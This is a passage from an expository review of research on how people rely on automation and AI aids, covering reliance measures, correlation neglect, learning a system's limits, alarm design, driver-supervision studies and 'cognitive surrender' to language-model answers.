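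The ratios have gaps too, because they ignore the 740 cases in which the radiologist and the aid agreed from the start, including the 20 in which both were wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) compares how three approaches to measurement treat such a shared error. Under the traditional approach, it counts as over-reliance if the operator sticks with the error. Schemmer and colleagues don't score it, because agreement doesn't show how the operator responds to advice. Under a third approach, which looks at whether technology dominates people's decisions, it is "detrimental reliance". The disagreement matters in practice because an aid that confirms an operator's mistake may end a search that would otherwise have continued.

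The ratios also require a first answer that the operator reached alone, which an officer steering by GPS or a programmer who asks a language model for code often doesn't have. They are also based on outcomes, so a reasonable decision to follow the aid counts against the operator if the aid turns out to be wrong. Even the best radiologist in the table scores 86 and 76 per cent rather than 100, partly because the aid is wrong in 3 per cent of familiar cases and nothing in the image shows the error.

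Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies up to 2025 that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance, eight agreement, and eight switching. Because the measures overlap so little, two studies that both find a design "improves reliance" may not be comparable. Twenty of the 22 used lay participants, and about a third simulated the AI system rather than building one.

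An earlier survey, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), covered 96 papers that tried to calibrate trust and concluded that the choice of measure often limits what the results can show. It included 40 online studies and 61 laboratory studies but no field studies, so almost all the findings from these measures come from people who had little to lose.

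### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

Many experiments have found that people with an AI aid do better than people alone but worse than the aid alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. Yet most of their errors come from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition causes the contradiction. If a radiologist is right in 80 per cent of cases and an aid is right in 90 per cent, the radiologist should accept every reading from the aid when nothing shows which ones are wrong. Every remaining error would then count as over-reliance, even though following the aid less would cause more errors.

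They therefore compare the operator with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and knows the probabilities, but does not know the answers. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the operator goes with the aid. Four scores follow, here in correct readings per 1,000 X-rays:

- The baseline is the better of the aid alone and the operator alone, which is 900.
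- The benchmark is what the rational decision-maker would achieve by choosing between the two case by case, which is 936.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score possible for someone who has to follow the aid exactly as often as the real operator does.
- The last is the operator's actual score.

Reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and it comes from following the aid too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the actual score, and it comes from following the aid in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the distance from baseline to benchmark (36 here), which is the most that combining the two sources could add.

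A hypothetical radiologist follows the aid in 80 per cent of disagreements, picked at random, and gets 880 readings right. The best reliance level is lower, at 67 per cent. A rational decision-maker who had to follow the aid in 80 per cent of disagreements would follow it in all the familiar ones and only as many unfamiliar ones as needed to reach 80 per cent, and would get about 922 right. Of the 56 readings the radiologist loses, 42 are discrimination loss and 14 are reliance loss, which is the only part that advice to trust the aid less would address.

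The split describes behaviour and can mislead about its causes. The radiologist who always follows the aid has a reliance loss of 36 and no discrimination loss, because following it in 100 per cent of cases leaves no choice of cases to get wrong. But this radiologist may follow it everywhere because they cannot tell familiar cases from unfamiliar ones. They would do worse if they were persuaded to follow it less often but given no help in choosing when.

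Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), participants answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test with an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve the results, and the original paper suggested over-reliance as the reason. The reanalysis also found that people followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept.

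In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained only slightly from using their judgments as well as the system's. No display could have made the combination much better than the AI alone, and comparing displays with each other would not have shown this. Participants who were told the system's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of important words, but a similar reliance loss.

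The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw both at once. Those who predicted first had a reliance level closer to the best one but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Most studies ask for a first answer so that they can measure reliance, but asking for it seems to change the reliance they are measuring.

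The main analysis overstated these discrimination losses. When each case is unique, as a written review is, nobody can estimate from the data how often the AI is right in cases exactly like it. The analysis therefore treated the observed outcomes as the true probabilities. Its rational decision-maker in effect knew the answers, which set the benchmark too high and made operators look worse at telling cases apart than they are. Guo and colleagues call this an upper bound and report that a more conservative version, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions. They also note that a discrimination loss may come from misjudging the AI or oneself, and that the method does not separate the two.

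### When the operator and the system share evidence

The X-ray example assumed that the radiologist and the aid make independent errors within each kind of case. Their errors often aren't independent, because both look at the same things. On the Royal Majesty, the two matching positions were both worked out from the same compass and speed log, so together they were hardly better evidence than one alone.

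Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model what happens when people overlook this. A worker must choose between two answers. The worker's evidence and the AI's evidence each consist of cues, and each adds up to a number that is positive if the cues favour one answer, negative if they favour the other, and larger when they are stronger. (Formally it is a log-likelihood ratio.) Call these numbers h for the human and a for the AI. If the two sets of cues were independent, the right thing to do would be to add the numbers and go by the sign of the total. A worker who treats them as independent therefore decides by

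h + βa,

where β is the worker's trust. At β = 1 the AI's evidence gets its full weight, and below 1 the worker discounts it.

The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the worker already has. When λ is high, adding the numbers counts the shared cues twice, so any error in those cues also counts twice. In the model, this double counting can outweigh the benefit of the AI's new cues, leaving the worker less accurate than without the AI, if λ is greater than 1 − β/2 and the AI is weak enough. The overlap must therefore be more than one half at full trust (β = 1) and more than three quarters at β = 0.5.

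Lower trust can raise accuracy even when the worker has learned nothing about the overlap, because a worker who gives less weight to the AI's evidence also gives less weight to the part they already knew. For example, a worker might be right 76.0 per cent of the time alone and an AI 69 per cent of the time, with the worker already knowing 90 per cent of the AI's cues. By the model's formula, full trust lowers the worker's accuracy to 75.3 per cent and half trust lowers it to 75.9 per cent. The best weight, about 0.18, raises it to 76.1 per cent, slightly better than ignoring the AI.

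These differences are small because, under the formula, the harm from double counting at full trust can never exceed about 1.4 percentage points, however much the evidence overlaps and however weak the AI is. A worker who gave the AI's evidence more than its full weight could lose more. With a strong AI, more trust helps, because a worker who discounts good new evidence loses accuracy, and the AI alone overtakes the pair sooner. The best weight depends on how much information the system has that the operator lacks, so the model doesn't support distrust in general.

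Kong and colleagues fitted the model to data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both language models from 2024. They used 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. The workers' accuracy rose from 61.2 per cent alone to 82.4 per cent with AI. Workers using GPT-4o reached 85.1 per cent, below the 88.4 per cent that GPT-4o scored by itself. Those using Llama reached 79.5 per cent, compared with 78.7 per cent for Llama by itself, a difference that could be due to chance.

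The estimate of β was 0.285, so workers gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the weight it should have had. A simulated rule that gave the same evidence its proper weight followed GPT-4o in about 92 per cent of disagreements, compared with 70 per cent for the workers. It raised accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7 per cent. For Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the workers being able to read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule had only the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on the question.

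That difference also casts some doubt on the figure of a quarter. To measure the strength of the AI's evidence, the researchers ran each model up to 50 times on each question and counted how often it was right. Workers never saw that number, so a low weight on it may mean that they distrusted the AI or that they couldn't tell which questions it was good at. Guo and colleagues would call the second a discrimination problem.

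ChatBench does not test the claim that lower trust can help. The estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, far below the level at which double counting does harm. Overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 0.20, and close to zero in moral reasoning. Workers relied too little on GPT-4o, and the data ruled out the possibility that they ignored overlap completely. For double counting to do harm, an aid would have to be less skilled than the expert using it and trained on much the same material.

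### Decisions without a known right answer

Every measure so far requires somebody to know which answers were right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many decisions do not allow this. They imagine a hiker at a fork in foggy mountains with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool was right that the path was shorter, and the hiker relied on it, so this would count as a success under any measure of calibration.

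Benk and Sokol trace the trouble to three assumptions behind trust calibration. The first is that there is a correct answer to compare with. The length of a path has one, but the question "which path should I take?" may not. The second is that the standard stays the same, whereas an AI system may change what its user believes or wants during the conversation. The third is that the problem is fixed, with known goals and options. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone experienced, but these options are left out when the only question is whether to trust the tool. Benk and Sokol borrow a distinction from decision theory between small worlds, where one can list the possible states and outcomes, and large worlds, where one cannot, and argue that trust calibration belongs in small worlds. They anticipate the objection that better mathematics would solve the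 problem, and respond that the framework of Guo and colleagues works only once someone has defined the decision.

The hiker's story fits decision theory quite easily if waiting and turning back count as options and injury counts as a loss. By that measure, the tool was at fault for minimising distance when the hiker needed shelter, and the hiker was at fault for treating an answer to one question as an answer to another. In Lee and See's framework, the hiker's error would be a mistake about the tool's purpose. The theory also does not need exact probabilities. If checking carries a loss of 1 and catches every error, and an uncaught error carries a loss of 20, an operator who can say only that the chance of error is between 10 and 40 per cent still knows that checking is worthwhile.

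Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline argued in 2025 that if a study leaves the decision problem unspecified, researchers can describe how people behaved but cannot judge whether they relied too much on the system. Calling reliance inappropriate implies that something else would have been better, which requires a standard. Benk and Sokol respond that this restricts the field to the least interesting settings. They prefer to judge the process, by whether a person structured the decision well and chose a suitable strategy, though they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

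The objection is weak for X-rays, where a biopsy or the course of the illness often settles the diagnosis later. It is stronger when someone asks a language model whether to change careers. No later event will show how the other choice would have turned out, and the conversation may change what the person wants from a job. A researcher can still measure reliance on the parts of the advice that can be checked, such as the salary figures the model quotes or the qualifications it lists.

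## How operators learn a system's limits

To learn a system's limits from experience, an operator has to see its outputs, find out whether they were right, decide what caused any failure, and work out which other cases the same cause would affect. The officers of the Royal Majesty had done all of this with GPS. They concluded that GPS was sound whenever the map was steady, which fitted everything they had seen.

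### Failures too rare to see

If a system always fails in a condition that comes up on average once in 200 uses, about 37 per cent of operators will not have met that condition after 200 uses (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Others will have met it two or three times. Two equally careful operators can therefore hold quite different beliefs about the same system.

Trust makes rare failures even harder to see, because people watch a trusted system less. Much of the evidence comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant where operators could leave the controllers on automatic or take manual control. *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), also found that operators checked automation more often when they didn't trust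 it. Operators may therefore not be watching when a controller that has worked well for weeks starts to fail.

### Finding out whether the output was right

Laboratory studies of learning usually give people the right answer immediately. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships on a maritime display with help from an automated aid. After each ship, the students saw the correct answer and estimated the probability that the aid would be right next time. In seven of the eight conditions, the aid's accuracy changed without warning. The students' estimates followed these changes with a lag and did not fully catch up. They also depended heavily on whether the aid had just been right or wrong.

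Feedback at work is usually poorer. A radiologist may wait months for a biopsy result, and a lawyer who asks a language model to summarise a contract may never learn that it left out a clause. People in this position judge an output by looking at it, so an error they don't notice counts as a success. If an X-ray aid is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the radiologist notices half of those errors, the aid will seem 95 per cent accurate. Fluent wording can also hide a language model's errors. People are likely to miss the most errors in the subjects they know least about, which may be where they most want help.

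Even when people can see every error a system makes, they may perceive a trend in its accuracy that does not exist. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) ran three experiments in which a system's accuracy stayed at 80 per cent and participants estimated it after each of three rounds.

In the first experiment, 107 online workers reviewed boxes that a system had supposedly drawn around faces in photographs. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. Across both groups, estimates of the system's accuracy fell between the first round and the third. Those who made corrections were more inclined to think the system had got worse. Some participants believed the system was learning from their answers, but this belief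 made no measurable difference.

In the other two experiments, 144 online workers and 94 students reviewed a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. This time the estimates rose over the three rounds, even among people who gave the program no feedback and had no reason to expect it to change. Correcting the program, or editing the list of five words that had most influenced its decision, made no measurable difference.

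Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that correcting a system lowers people's trust in it when the errors are a matter of fact. Their first experiment supports this only weakly, because the two groups did not differ significantly in trust and the difference in their accuracy estimates fell just short of significance. A 2020 study by the same team found a clearer effect, but the new experiment reuses part of its data, so the two are not independent.

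It is also unclear why estimates fell in one task and rose in the other. The researchers point out that a face is either there or not, whereas people can disagree about which words matter most in a passage, and that the errors with faces were obvious. The program that sorted passages also showed the words behind each decision, which may have made its mistakes look more reasonable. Any of these differences could explain the result, but the experiments did not test them separately.

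### What one error does to the estimate

In the first experiment of Lee's dissertation, some faults in the pasteurisation plant were brief and others continued. The effects of both on trust spread over several trials. A simplified time-series equation, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen:

Tₜ = 24 + 0.7Tₜ₋₁ − 20Fₜ

Here Tₜ is trust on trial t, on a scale from 0 to 100, and Fₜ is 1 if a fault occurs on that trial and 0 otherwise. Without faults, trust settles at 80. A single fault cuts it to 60, and over the next three trials it recovers to 66, 70 and 73. If the fault continues for four trials, trust falls to 60, 46, 36 and 29. Recovery is slow because 70 per cent of any shortfall carries over to the next trial.

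In Lee's second experiment, a time-series model accounted for most of the variation in reliance. The model included self-confidence and individual biases as well as trust, so its good fit doesn't show how well faults alone predict trust.

The ship experiments allow a closer look at single errors. One of the models that Strickland and colleagues compared was the delta rule, in which each experience moves the estimate part of the way towards the latest result:

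new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. This is a discrete form of the differential equation for trust that Lee and See reported, updated after each experience, with α in place of 1/τ.

A version with two learning rates fitted best in seven of the eight conditions. It assumes that people keep a slow estimate and a fast one. They normally report the slow estimate, but switch to the fast one when the gap between them passes a threshold. In one group the average slow rate was 0.03, the average fast rate 0.35 and the average threshold 31 percentage points. With those values, someone who thinks the aid is 90 per cent reliable will respond to a run of results like this:

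| Latest result | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Estimate reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 87% | 59% | 29 points | 87% |
| Wrong again | 85% | 38% | 47 points | 38% |
| Right | 85% | 60% | 25 points | 85% |

A single error barely changes the reported estimate, a second consecutive error makes it drop sharply, and one success restores it. Individuals varied a good deal around such averages. Among participants whose data clearly favoured one model, between 7 and 47 per cent, depending on the condition, were best fitted by a model with no learning.

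A slow rate of 0.03 also explains the lag. If the aid's reliability suddenly drops from 95 to 55 per cent, the slow estimate will still be about 67 per cent after 40 more ships.

Research on algorithm aversion suggests that errors can have more lasting effects. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it, even when using it would still have improved their results. In a 2018 paper, they found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output even slightly.

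The newer experiments suggest that visible errors don't always have this effect. The students classifying ships saw the aid make dozens of errors, yet their estimates kept moving back towards its true reliability. In the textbook experiments, people saw the program get one answer in five wrong and came to think better of it. But these results concern beliefs about accuracy, and someone can believe that an aid is right three times out of four and still refuse to use it. Expectations may matter too. Merritt and Ilgen found in 2008 that people who expected the most from automation lost the most trust when it failed.

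### Learning from remembered cases

The delta rule keeps a running average, which cannot represent a limit such as "the aid fails when its data are old". To learn such a limit, people need to remember the circumstances of each success and failure. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes how this might work, using ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory and decision-making.

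They compared their model with data from 16 people who had each searched 572 aerial images for a target. *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, by Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues, had used the same data for an earlier version of the model. For each image, participants chose between an automated aid, which pointed to a location at once but was right 70 per cent of the time, and a "commander", which was always right but took five seconds to respond. The aid failed if its data were more than 24 hours old or came from only one sensor. Depending on the condition, participants saw the age of the data, the number of sensors, or both.

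The model stores each search as a record of the circumstances, the choice and the outcome. When a new search begins, it retrieves the stored cases and gives more weight to those that resemble the present one, are recent or have occurred often. The effect of recency and frequency comes from a quantity called activation:

A = ln(Σ tⱼ⁻ᵈ) + noise

Here tⱼ is the time since the jth time the case occurred, and d is the rate at which memories fade, set at 0.5. The model uses these weights to average the outcomes of the stored cases, then picks the guide with the shorter expected search time. It calculates the aid's expected reliability in the same way.

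Suppose the model has stored five equally similar cases, from one to five trials ago, and the aid was right in four of them. If we ignore noise and make each case's weight proportional to t⁻⁰·⁵, where t is the number of trials since the case, the relative weights are 1, 0.71, 0.58, 0.50 and 0.45. The expected reliability is then 69 per cent if the failure was the most recent case and 86 per cent if it was the oldest. A simple count would give 80 per cent either way.

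Both the participants and the model overestimated the aid's reliability, which was 70 per cent. The participants' average ratings in the four conditions ranged from 74 to 82 per cent, and the model's estimates ranged from 77 to 81 per cent. They probably overestimated it because they learned mainly from searches in which they had chosen the aid. The model's aid was right on 77 to 82 per cent of those searches, because the model tended to avoid it when the data looked poor. Similarly, a radiologist who used an X-ray aid only for familiar images might see it succeed 97 per cent of the time and expect too much of it on unfamiliar ones.

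The timing of failures also affected reliance in simulations. Lebiere and colleagues added enough random failures to lower the aid's reliability to about 63 per cent. When only the age of the data was visible, the model's use of the commander rose from 28 to 40 per cent of searches. It rose to 49 per cent when the same number of failures fell in the first third of the searches. Early failures may reduce reliance more because an operator who has stopped using an aid doesn't see evidence that it has improved. These are a model's predictions, and people may react differently.

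Strickland and colleagues did not test this model. The memory models they did test mostly fitted worse than the two-speed rule, but those models did not match past cases by circumstances such as the age of the data. A running average can produce well-calibrated trust, but resolution in trust requires some memory of when the system failed.

### Working out the cause

An operator who can see only one of two possible causes will be unable to explain some failures. In the search task, participants who saw only the age of the data sometimes watched the aid fail on fresh data because the data came from a single sensor. Having only one cue also made the model less accurate at identifying when to avoid the aid. When the model chose the commander, the aid would have failed about 48 per cent of the time with one cue visible, compared with 81 per cent with both. People did better than the model with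 a single cue, and Blaha and colleagues suggest they may have carried over what they had learned in other conditions.

Railway signallers in Britain work with Automated Route Setting (ARS), a system that sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late trains go first. ARS does not show which route it will set next, so signallers rely on experience to judge when to step in. They can set a route before ARS does, or switch it off for a section of track. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied 21 signallers with at least five years' experience of the system. A researcher watched them in 90-minute sessions, recorded their activity every five seconds, and then asked them to rate 19 statements about ARS.

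The signallers largely agreed that ARS worked well in normal running and that its main limit was poor performance during disruption. They differed much more in how much they intervened. Interventions took up between 1 and 19 per cent of a session, even though signallers at the same workstation dealt with almost identical traffic. Balfe and colleagues compared eight signallers who intervened relatively little with five who intervened a lot. Those who intervened less reported more trust in ARS and were more likely to say that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated its competence.

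In the pasteurisation experiments, by contrast, trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. One explanation is that the signallers already knew how competent ARS was, so their trust varied with how well they thought they could predict it. Also unlike in the laboratory, signallers who watched the screens more did not report less trust.

The evidence for the role of understanding is modest. Signallers rated their own understanding, and nobody tested it. Those who intervened less were also more likely to agree that ARS "gives explicit information on its intended actions", although ARS does not show which route it will set. Some of their answers may therefore reflect a generally favourable view of the system. The researchers also ran many tests on few people, comparing nineteen statements with three kinds of activity. About three of these 57 tests would be significant by chance,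 and the researchers found nine. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation when trains were running smoothly, intervened far more on one day than on the other. The study also does not show that intervening less was better for the trains.

### From one fault to other functions

Once operators notice a fault, they have to decide what else it affects. In the pasteurisation plant, any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even a fault that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems.

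Judging one function of a machine by another seems reasonable in a plant, where the two may share a faulty part. It is harder with software, because users often cannot tell which functions share a part. Two warning systems in a car may use the same camera or separate sensors. A language model answers questions about arithmetic, law and medicine in the same window, so a user may treat it as one component. The user may then stop trusting its translations after catching it inventing a court case, or trust the court cases it cites because it translates well.

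In *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, Long, Lee and colleagues (2020) repeated the plant experiments with a reprogrammed version of the simulation, after the team's earlier attempt had failed to reproduce the original results. Two more experiments did not support the claim that trust starts with faith, and dependability appeared to matter more from the beginning. These replications concerned the order in which trust develops, so they do not settle whether distrust spreads as Muir and Moray described.

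People also generalise from how difficult a task seems. If a colleague gets a simple sum wrong, operators naturally doubt that colleague's work on harder ones, because people usually master simple arithmetic first. A system trained on examples need not learn in that order, so a seemingly basic mistake, such as missing a face in a photograph, may be a poor guide to how well it handles tasks that people find hard.

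### Uneven ability and new versions

When a system's ability varies from task to task, an operator needs separate evidence for each kind of task. Suppose a language model does 20 kinds of work for an office, and someone checks 100 of its outputs, five of each kind, without finding an error. If the model were equally good at everything, an error rate above about 3 per cent would be unlikely. If its ability varies, five faultless outputs of one kind are compatible with an error rate of up to 45 per cent for that kind, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Few people will check enough outputs to do better, so they group tasks by topic or apparent difficulty, and the limits they learn are accurate only to the extent that the system performs similarly on the tasks within each group.

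New versions make a system's limits harder to learn. Developers may replace a language model within months, and the new version can be better at most tasks and worse at a few. Operators who learned that the old version could not handle spreadsheets may keep checking work that no longer needs it, or never try the task again. They may also miss a new weakness in summarising reports because the old version did this well.

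The learning rates from the ship experiments suggest roughly how long an outdated belief could last. A person who uses a model for a particular task twice a week will see about 26 outputs in three months. At a learning rate of 0.03, 45 per cent of the gap between the old belief and the new performance would remain after those outputs, and another version might already be close to release. People may adjust faster than this when they know that a system has changed. In the memory model, cases from before a change dominate at first because there are more of them, and lose influence only as they fade and new cases accumulate.

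A system can also get worse without an update. Honeycutt and colleagues note that training data may represent current cases less well as conditions change, which researchers call concept drift. For example, an X-ray aid might become less accurate after a hospital buys a new scanner.

Operators can learn about a new version faster by keeping a set of past cases with known answers and rerunning them after each update. Twenty cases would probably reveal a large change, but a version that is wrong 10 per cent of the time would get all twenty right about one time in eight.

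## How a perceived limit changes reliance, or fails to

An operator who has learned where a system fails still has to act on that knowledge. Sometimes operators do so almost automatically, as when the officers of the Royal Majesty took the autopilot off GPS steering because the map was jumping. In other cases, they know about a limit, or could easily suspect one, and keep relying on the system as before.

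### Trust measured against self-confidence

What an operator does about a limit depends on the alternative, which in the pasteurisation plant was manual control. Lee and Moray's 1994 paper on the plant therefore considered operators' confidence in their own ability to run it by hand, as well as their trust in the controllers. The use of automatic control followed the difference between the two. It also depended on how much the operator had used it on the previous trial and on each person's general inclination. A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, is

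Aₜ = 0.6Aₜ₋₁ + 0.3(Tₜ − Sₜ) + 20

where Aₜ is the percentage of time on automatic in trial t, and T and S are trust and self-confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

In one example, an experienced operator with trust at 80 and self-confidence at 60 settles into using automatic control 65 per cent of the time. The operator then discovers a weakness in the controller, and trust falls to 50. Use of automatic control drops to 56 per cent on the next trial, then to 51 and 47, and eventually settles at 42.5. A novice with the same initial trust but a self-confidence of only 30 starts at 87.5 per cent. After the same discovery and loss of trust, the novice settles at 65 per cent, the experienced operator's level before finding the weakness.

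Some faults also make a plant harder to run by hand. If such a fault lowers an operator's trust and self-confidence by 30 points each, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the operator's behaviour. Balfe and colleagues note that operators in the plant studies turned to the automation during faults they could not manage by hand, even though its reliability was low. These operators had judged their own limits to be worse than the automation's, but an observer might conclude that they had not noticed the automation's limits.

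### False alarms and missed faults

An alarm can sound when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or stay silent when something is (a miss). Joachim Meyer distinguished two behaviours that these errors affect. Compliance is responding when an alarm sounds. Reliance, in a narrower sense than usual, is taking silence to mean that all is well, as *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* explains. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and misses should mainly reduce reliance.

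Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 checks involve a real fault, and compare two alarms.

| | Sensitive alarm | Cautious alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 49 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| False alarms | 190 | 10 |
| Chance that an alarm is true | 21% | 78% |
| Chance of a fault during silence | 0.13% | 1.6% |

It makes sense for operators to confirm a sensitive alarm before acting and relax when it is silent, but to act at once on a cautious alarm and keep checking the instruments when it is silent. Designers of safety systems usually prefer sensitive alarms because they want to miss as few critical events as possible. Researchers call disuse caused by frequent false alarms the cry-wolf phenomenon, and according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, it can make operators respond more slowly as well as less often.

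False alarms give operators almost no reason to doubt an alarm's silence. If the sensitive alarm gave 10 false alarms instead of 190, the chance of a fault during silence would only fall from 0.13 to 0.11 per cent. But in 2007 Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley reported that an aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance with alarms and confidence in silence, whereas an aid prone to misses seemed to affect only confidence in silence. One possible reason is that operators who are tired of false alarms start watching the raw instruments all the time.

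Results for drivers are less consistent. In the first experiment of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, the warning system missed some hazards but gave no false alarms. In the second it also gave false alarms, and participants ignored its warnings whether its reliability was high or low. Earlier simulator studies disagree about whether more false alarms reduce compliance. One found a benefit from false alarms, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

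### Watching a system that rarely fails

An operator has to be watching a system to notice a failure that sets off no alarm. In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers in a flight simulation did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were detecting far fewer of its failures than the others. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people detected failures efficiently whether reliability was constant or varied.

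The volunteers could evidently spot the failures, so the most likely explanation is that they focused on the tasks that clearly needed attention. Variation in reliability may have helped by reminding people that the automation could fail. Another study, described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, found that people caught more failures when automation was less reliable, but still did worse than people doing the job by hand.

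### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether keeping drivers' eyes on the road would be enough to make them avoid an obstacle. They recruited 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. Each supervised a car that steered itself and kept its distance behind a lead car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, leaving the driver about three seconds to react. The obstacle had been briefly visible from a bend 14 seconds before it.

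In the first experiment, 30 drivers were asked to supervise a car after being told it could drive itself for the whole route. More than a third looked away or closed their eyes for over eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when an obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself in this experiment but not in the next two, where the researchers tried to prevent collisions with instructions and reminders.

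The 16 drivers in the second experiment read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their duty to supervise it, and received warnings if they looked away too long. The 60 drivers in the third experiment had half an hour of training, usually in a classroom between a day and two weeks before the drive. The training stated that the car did not detect objects on the road and that the driver had to brake or steer around them. Half also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

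In the second and third experiments, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the obstacle. The classroom group did about as badly as the group with the manual, with 16 of 60 crashing compared with 5 of 16. Reminders to keep hands on the wheel did not help either, with nine of the 30 drivers who received them crashing compared with seven of the 30 who did not. All five drivers who crashed in the second experiment were looking ahead throughout the last five seconds.

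Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. One said, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag". Of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Half an hour of smooth driving seems to have influenced them more than the training did. Afterwards, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at an average of 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for the others, though the outcome may have affected their answers.

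Attention still mattered. In the third experiment, 38 per cent of the drivers who crashed glanced away from the road in the last five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of those who avoided the obstacle. Every driver whose car failed to brake had received at least the manual, so the study can't show that training is useless. The setting may also have encouraged passivity, because test staff sat in the car, there was no other traffic, and some drivers in the second experiment thought hitting the target would probably not be dangerous.

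Results from ordinary driving are more reassuring. For its *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, the US road safety agency NHTSA observed 120 drivers who borrowed cars with automated steering and speed control for four weeks. They drove 70,384 miles with both functions on. They sometimes did other things at the wheel, but this was unrelated to whether the functions were in use, and they responded well when the car prompted them to take over. The prompt signalled that the car had reached a limit, whereas the drivers on the test track got no prompt when the obstacle appeared and had to predict the failure themselves.

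### Adopting an AI system's answer

Someone who asks an AI system a question usually has time to compare its answer with their own reasoning. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that people often skip this comparison. They call adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from offloading, in which a person hands over a limited task, such as a sum to a calculator, but keeps control of the reasoning.

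Their three experiments used questions that have an obvious but wrong answer. In a well-known example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o, and hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, at random.

In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without AI answered 46 per cent of the questions correctly. Those with access to AI answered 71 per cent correctly when it was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. When people consulted it, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. Average confidence was 77 per cent with AI and 65 per cent without, even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

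The figure of 80 per cent exaggerates the AI's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and more than half of the answers given without AI were wrong. The fall in accuracy from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure of the harm. A person's final answer also reveals little about how much thought went into it, so someone who worked through the problem and made the usual mistake would count as having surrendered.

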